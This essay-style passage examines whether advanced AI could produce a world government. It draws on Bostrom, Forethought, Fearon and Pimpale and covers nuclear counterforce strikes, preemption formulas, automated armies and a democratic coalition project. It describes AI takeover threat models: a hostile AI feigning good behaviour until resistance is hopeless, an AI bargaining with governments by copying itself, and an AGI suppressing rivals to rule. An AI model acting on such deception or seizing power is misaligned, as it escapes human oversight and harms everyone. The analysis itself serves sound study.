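In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. Bostrom later wrote that a singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or a single dominant AI. A singleton need not be legitimate, so an AI project that ruled the world by force would be a singleton without meeting Weber's definition of a state.

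*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes two ways in which rapid technological progress could lead to global government. One country or coalition might become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions to manage the changes and avoid racing one another.

The aim in 1946 was also agreement, but neither superpower would take the first risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could make promises between states easier to keep. For example, two countries could program their automated armies to obey a treaty and let each other verify the programming.

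Hobbes thought that promises were worthless without a power to enforce them. If a government could prove that its army was unable to attack, its promise not to attack would be worth something even without a sovereign above it, although the government might keep a second army hidden. This is an inference from Hobbes, and it supports Deudney's position more than Craig's, because states that could bind themselves would have less need for a world state.

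### How large is the lead?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If the past century had gone that quickly, the Manhattan Project would have started three months before Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Their reason is that the world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total intellectual work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much of this work as people do, the combined total will grow much faster.

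They also explain how a small lead could grow. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the one that started a year earlier stays ahead by the same multiple, but if growth speeds up, the multiple increases. In their toy example, an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²). A leader one period ahead is then e^((t+1)²−t²) times as large as the follower, which is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and 150 times at *t* = 2. This assumes the follower never copies the leader.

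AI may already be speeding up its own development, as Amodei said in September. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI. But faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount, since researchers still have to choose good experiments and wait for the results.

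The American lead over Chinese models also looks small. Amodei puts it at 6 to 12 months at most, and Raschka estimated that the best downloadable model was only about three months behind. Raschka compared only publicly available models, so the true gap could be larger.

A three-month lead could matter a great deal if AI made research ten times faster, because it would equal two and a half years of research at the old pace. But the follower would still reach the same point three months later. The leader would have to turn its advantage into power within that time, or use it to hold the follower back.

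The political scientist James Fearon points out in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that building things takes longer than designing them. A country with a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories to build the drones, and then an army that can reorganize to use them. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). AI may shorten such projects, but probably not to three months.

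A project trying to rule the world would therefore do better to start with steps that don't need factories. It could sabotage its rivals' computers, keep them from stealing its models, and persuade foreign officials to wait. Forethought mentions sabotage and persuasion, which seem more plausible as early steps than a new army. Stealing the models would help rivals, and in the same collection as Fearon, Miles Brundage reports a RAND finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers.

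AI could also spread power out. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, warn that AI might produce a despotic state through surveillance, or might weaken states by making other groups more capable than states.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made it impossible to create a world state by conquest. AI could make it possible again if it allowed one country to destroy every rival's warheads before anyone fired them. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals without suffering unacceptable damage. The writers below don't set out to test Deudney's argument, so applying their work to it is an inference.

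In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) suggests that a country with a large AI lead might be able to do this by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to find and sink submarines, find mobile launchers, destroy missile silos and shoot down anything that survived. It would also have to stop the victim from launching on warning, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that these tasks are possible but have always cost too much, and that AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper to develop and produce.

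Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million. An attacker can then build more missiles than an equally rich defender can afford to stop. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender can afford to stop them all. The leading country could also put many radar satellites in orbit to look for submarines' wakes, and then follow the submarines with underwater drones.

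Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, rockets would be only two or three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, it would also have to cut the remaining costs, including materials and technicians, by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale says many components could become much cheaper, since a device that helps satellites navigate can sell for over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. But a rival only three months behind in AI would soon make similar savings.

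Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable. Governments could hide warheads among decoys or put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. They might also smuggle bombs into the attacker's country beforehand. A general could choose a plan by tossing a coin in private, and no amount of intelligence would predict the result. The attacker would also need thousands of machines to work correctly the first time, without being able to rehearse the whole attack.

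An attacker that has to destroy 1,000 missiles, with a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one, will destroy them all only about 37 per cent of the time. If it can also shoot down 90 per cent of the survivors, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 90 per cent, which is why Pimpale gives missile defence such a large role. But these figures hold only if failures are independent, and one mistake in the software that finds submarines could cause the attacker to miss every submarine.

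A government might accept some risk if the prize were large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 10 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is above 910. If the chance is 90 per cent, a prize of about 12 is enough. AI could therefore weaken deterrence long before it made a strike certain to work, although few leaders would risk losing several cities based on this calculation.

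Rendall and colleagues object that people may be unable to judge what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent, much as gorillas can't judge what people could do to them. They quote a 2024 article on superintelligence by Deudney, who usually mentions AI only in passing, and Devanshu Singh. It says a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Fearon replies to this kind of argument that people can't usefully discuss policy if they may imagine an AI with any ability at all. But he admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

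Fearon's case is stronger for the next few years, especially against a large arsenal. Its weakness is that defenders also need time to respond. A country that learned in 2032 that its submarines could be detected might not have new ones until the 2040s. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons therefore protect countries without comparable AI only temporarily. Still, a conqueror would have to disarm every nuclear rival, and those it attacked later would have seen the first attack.

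Deudney had left open one possible means of conquest, control of the space around the Earth. Pimpale's plan includes tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. If they worked, the country that owned them could decide who else was allowed to use space.

### Could a hostile AI unite the world?

Deudney also thought that states couldn't unite against a common enemy, because the world has no outsiders. A hostile superintelligence might change that, though this, too, is an inference from his theory. Unlike climate change, an AI could have its own aims and resist attempts to stop it, more like an invading army. According to Mikhail Gorbachev, Ronald Reagan asked him in 1985 whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States, and Gorbachev said it would.

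A hostile AI would be harder to recognize as a threat than aliens would be. It would come from some country's laboratory, and its makers might insist that it was working properly. It would have a reason to behave well until resistance was hopeless. If it revealed itself early, people could probably defeat it without a world government, but if it waited, they would have no time to form one.

An AI could also bargain. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send copies of itself to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A weak government might accept, just as weak governments have often allied with a powerful invader against their neighbours. Even a successful alliance might not last. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Hitler together but became rivals within a few years of beating him.

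Rendall and colleagues cite several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI systems broke rules, but such incidents have not so far frightened governments into anything like a union. The United States and China agreed on a reporting channel in September, which falls well short of a common authority.

AI might instead become the world government itself. Rendall and colleagues say a state with superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy, but an AI outside human control might end up at the top. In *AI will create a World Government*, Straus (2025) thinks this is nearly inevitable because the first AGI would stop others from emerging and want a stable world. He argues that anything possible becomes inevitable given enough time, but that isn't true if the probability of the event falls quickly enough. Several similar AGIs might also appear at about the same time.

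### Rule without willing soldiers

Wendt expects an unequal world empire to break down eventually, partly because its ruler has to pay for guards and put up with reluctant workers. Applying this to AI is again an inference. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how AI could remove most of these burdens. Even dictators now depend on supporters who can desert them. An army of robots trained to obey would not refuse orders the way an elite KGB unit did in August 1991, when it was told to storm the Russian parliament and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed.

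A ruler with reliably obedient machines would no longer face the problem of how to control the guards, which Hume and Kavka raised. Robots could also do the work that subjects did badly or refused to do. People would still want recognition, but they could no longer impose serious consequences on a ruler who withheld it.

AI could also help a regime last. A ruler's supporters grow old, change their minds and have children who disagree with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a loyal AI and keep replacing its workers with fresh copies. AI could read everyone's messages and might be able to tell when people were lying. If the regime ruled the whole world, no foreign country could undermine it.

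If this is right, Wendt's process could also end in a world empire with automated soldiers, which could be stable without giving its subjects equal rights. Wendt could reply that Hegel's master still wants respect from people he regards as equals. But members of a small ruling group could get that respect from one another, as slave owners did.

Such a regime would still have weaknesses. Somebody who hacked into a robot army would control all of it, whereas bribing a human guard wins over only that guard. The ruler's heirs might fight over whose orders the machines should follow. The ruler would also need to have found a way to make AI obey permanently, under conditions nobody had tested. These difficulties could bring the regime down, but a coup among the rulers wouldn't necessarily give anyone else more rights.

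*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* offers a more hopeful view of rule by the AI itself. A superintelligence with no rivals would gain from whatever people produced, so it might tax them instead of destroying them. It would have this incentive only while human labour was valuable. If machines did 99 per cent of the work, an AI might care more about the land and energy people used than about what they produced.

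### Striking before it is too late

A country that expects a rival to gain control of the world has a reason to attack first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this pressure is stronger than in a nuclear stand-off. A nuclear power can wait because it can strike back later, but a country that loses the race to AGI may have nothing left to strike back with. The model assumes that the winner dominates completely, which is disputed. If Fearon is right, the loser would keep its nuclear deterrent, so a country that is falling behind has much less reason to attack first.

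Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would start a preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that neither could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using those weapons. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the AI chips, could also turn into a war more easily.

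Smaller countries have fewer options. One is to ally with a superpower and hope that it will still respect their sovereignty after it wins, which eva b calls the "Vassal's Wager" in a post on the forum LessWrong.

### A coalition of democracies

Forethought recommends that if the first AGI project might become a world government, several democratic governments should run it together. Companies aren't designed to govern, and a single government might become a dictatorship. Including every country would be more democratic, but Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. It holds these views weakly and says other considerations could outweigh them.

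Countries would have fixed, unequal shares of the vote. One vote per country would give each of about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States, while one vote per person might let a country take over by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and assurances that it would respect their sovereignty.

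Forethought illustrates the advantage of sharing control with a calculation. Suppose each leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into a dictatorship, and at least four would have to cooperate to do it. If their aims are independent, the chance that all four want it is 0.2^4, or 0.16 per cent. But if most of the data centres are in the United States, an American president might not need anyone's help, in which case the chance would be 20 per cent. The atomic consultants of 1946 wanted to spread the dangerous plants among several countries for much the same reason. Spreading out data centres would help less, because one member could copy the AI and run it elsewhere.

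A democratic government does not remove the danger either. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which an American defence agency builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme refuses to give it up. Congress could pass a law and the president could send troops, but the superintelligence could defeat them. To prevent this, the builders would have to design the system so that no single person could command it, much as Deudney wants several authorities to control a nuclear launch.

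Finally, Forethought would make the arrangement temporary and let its members agree on a permanent one later, with advice from AI. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, an international satellite organization founded in 1964 under interim terms that gave the United States most of the votes. In 1971, members agreed on new terms that reduced the American share. But Intelsat could never have overpowered its members. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore its expiry date or break its promises to countries outside it. Governments would need a way to enforce these promises before the project became that powerful.
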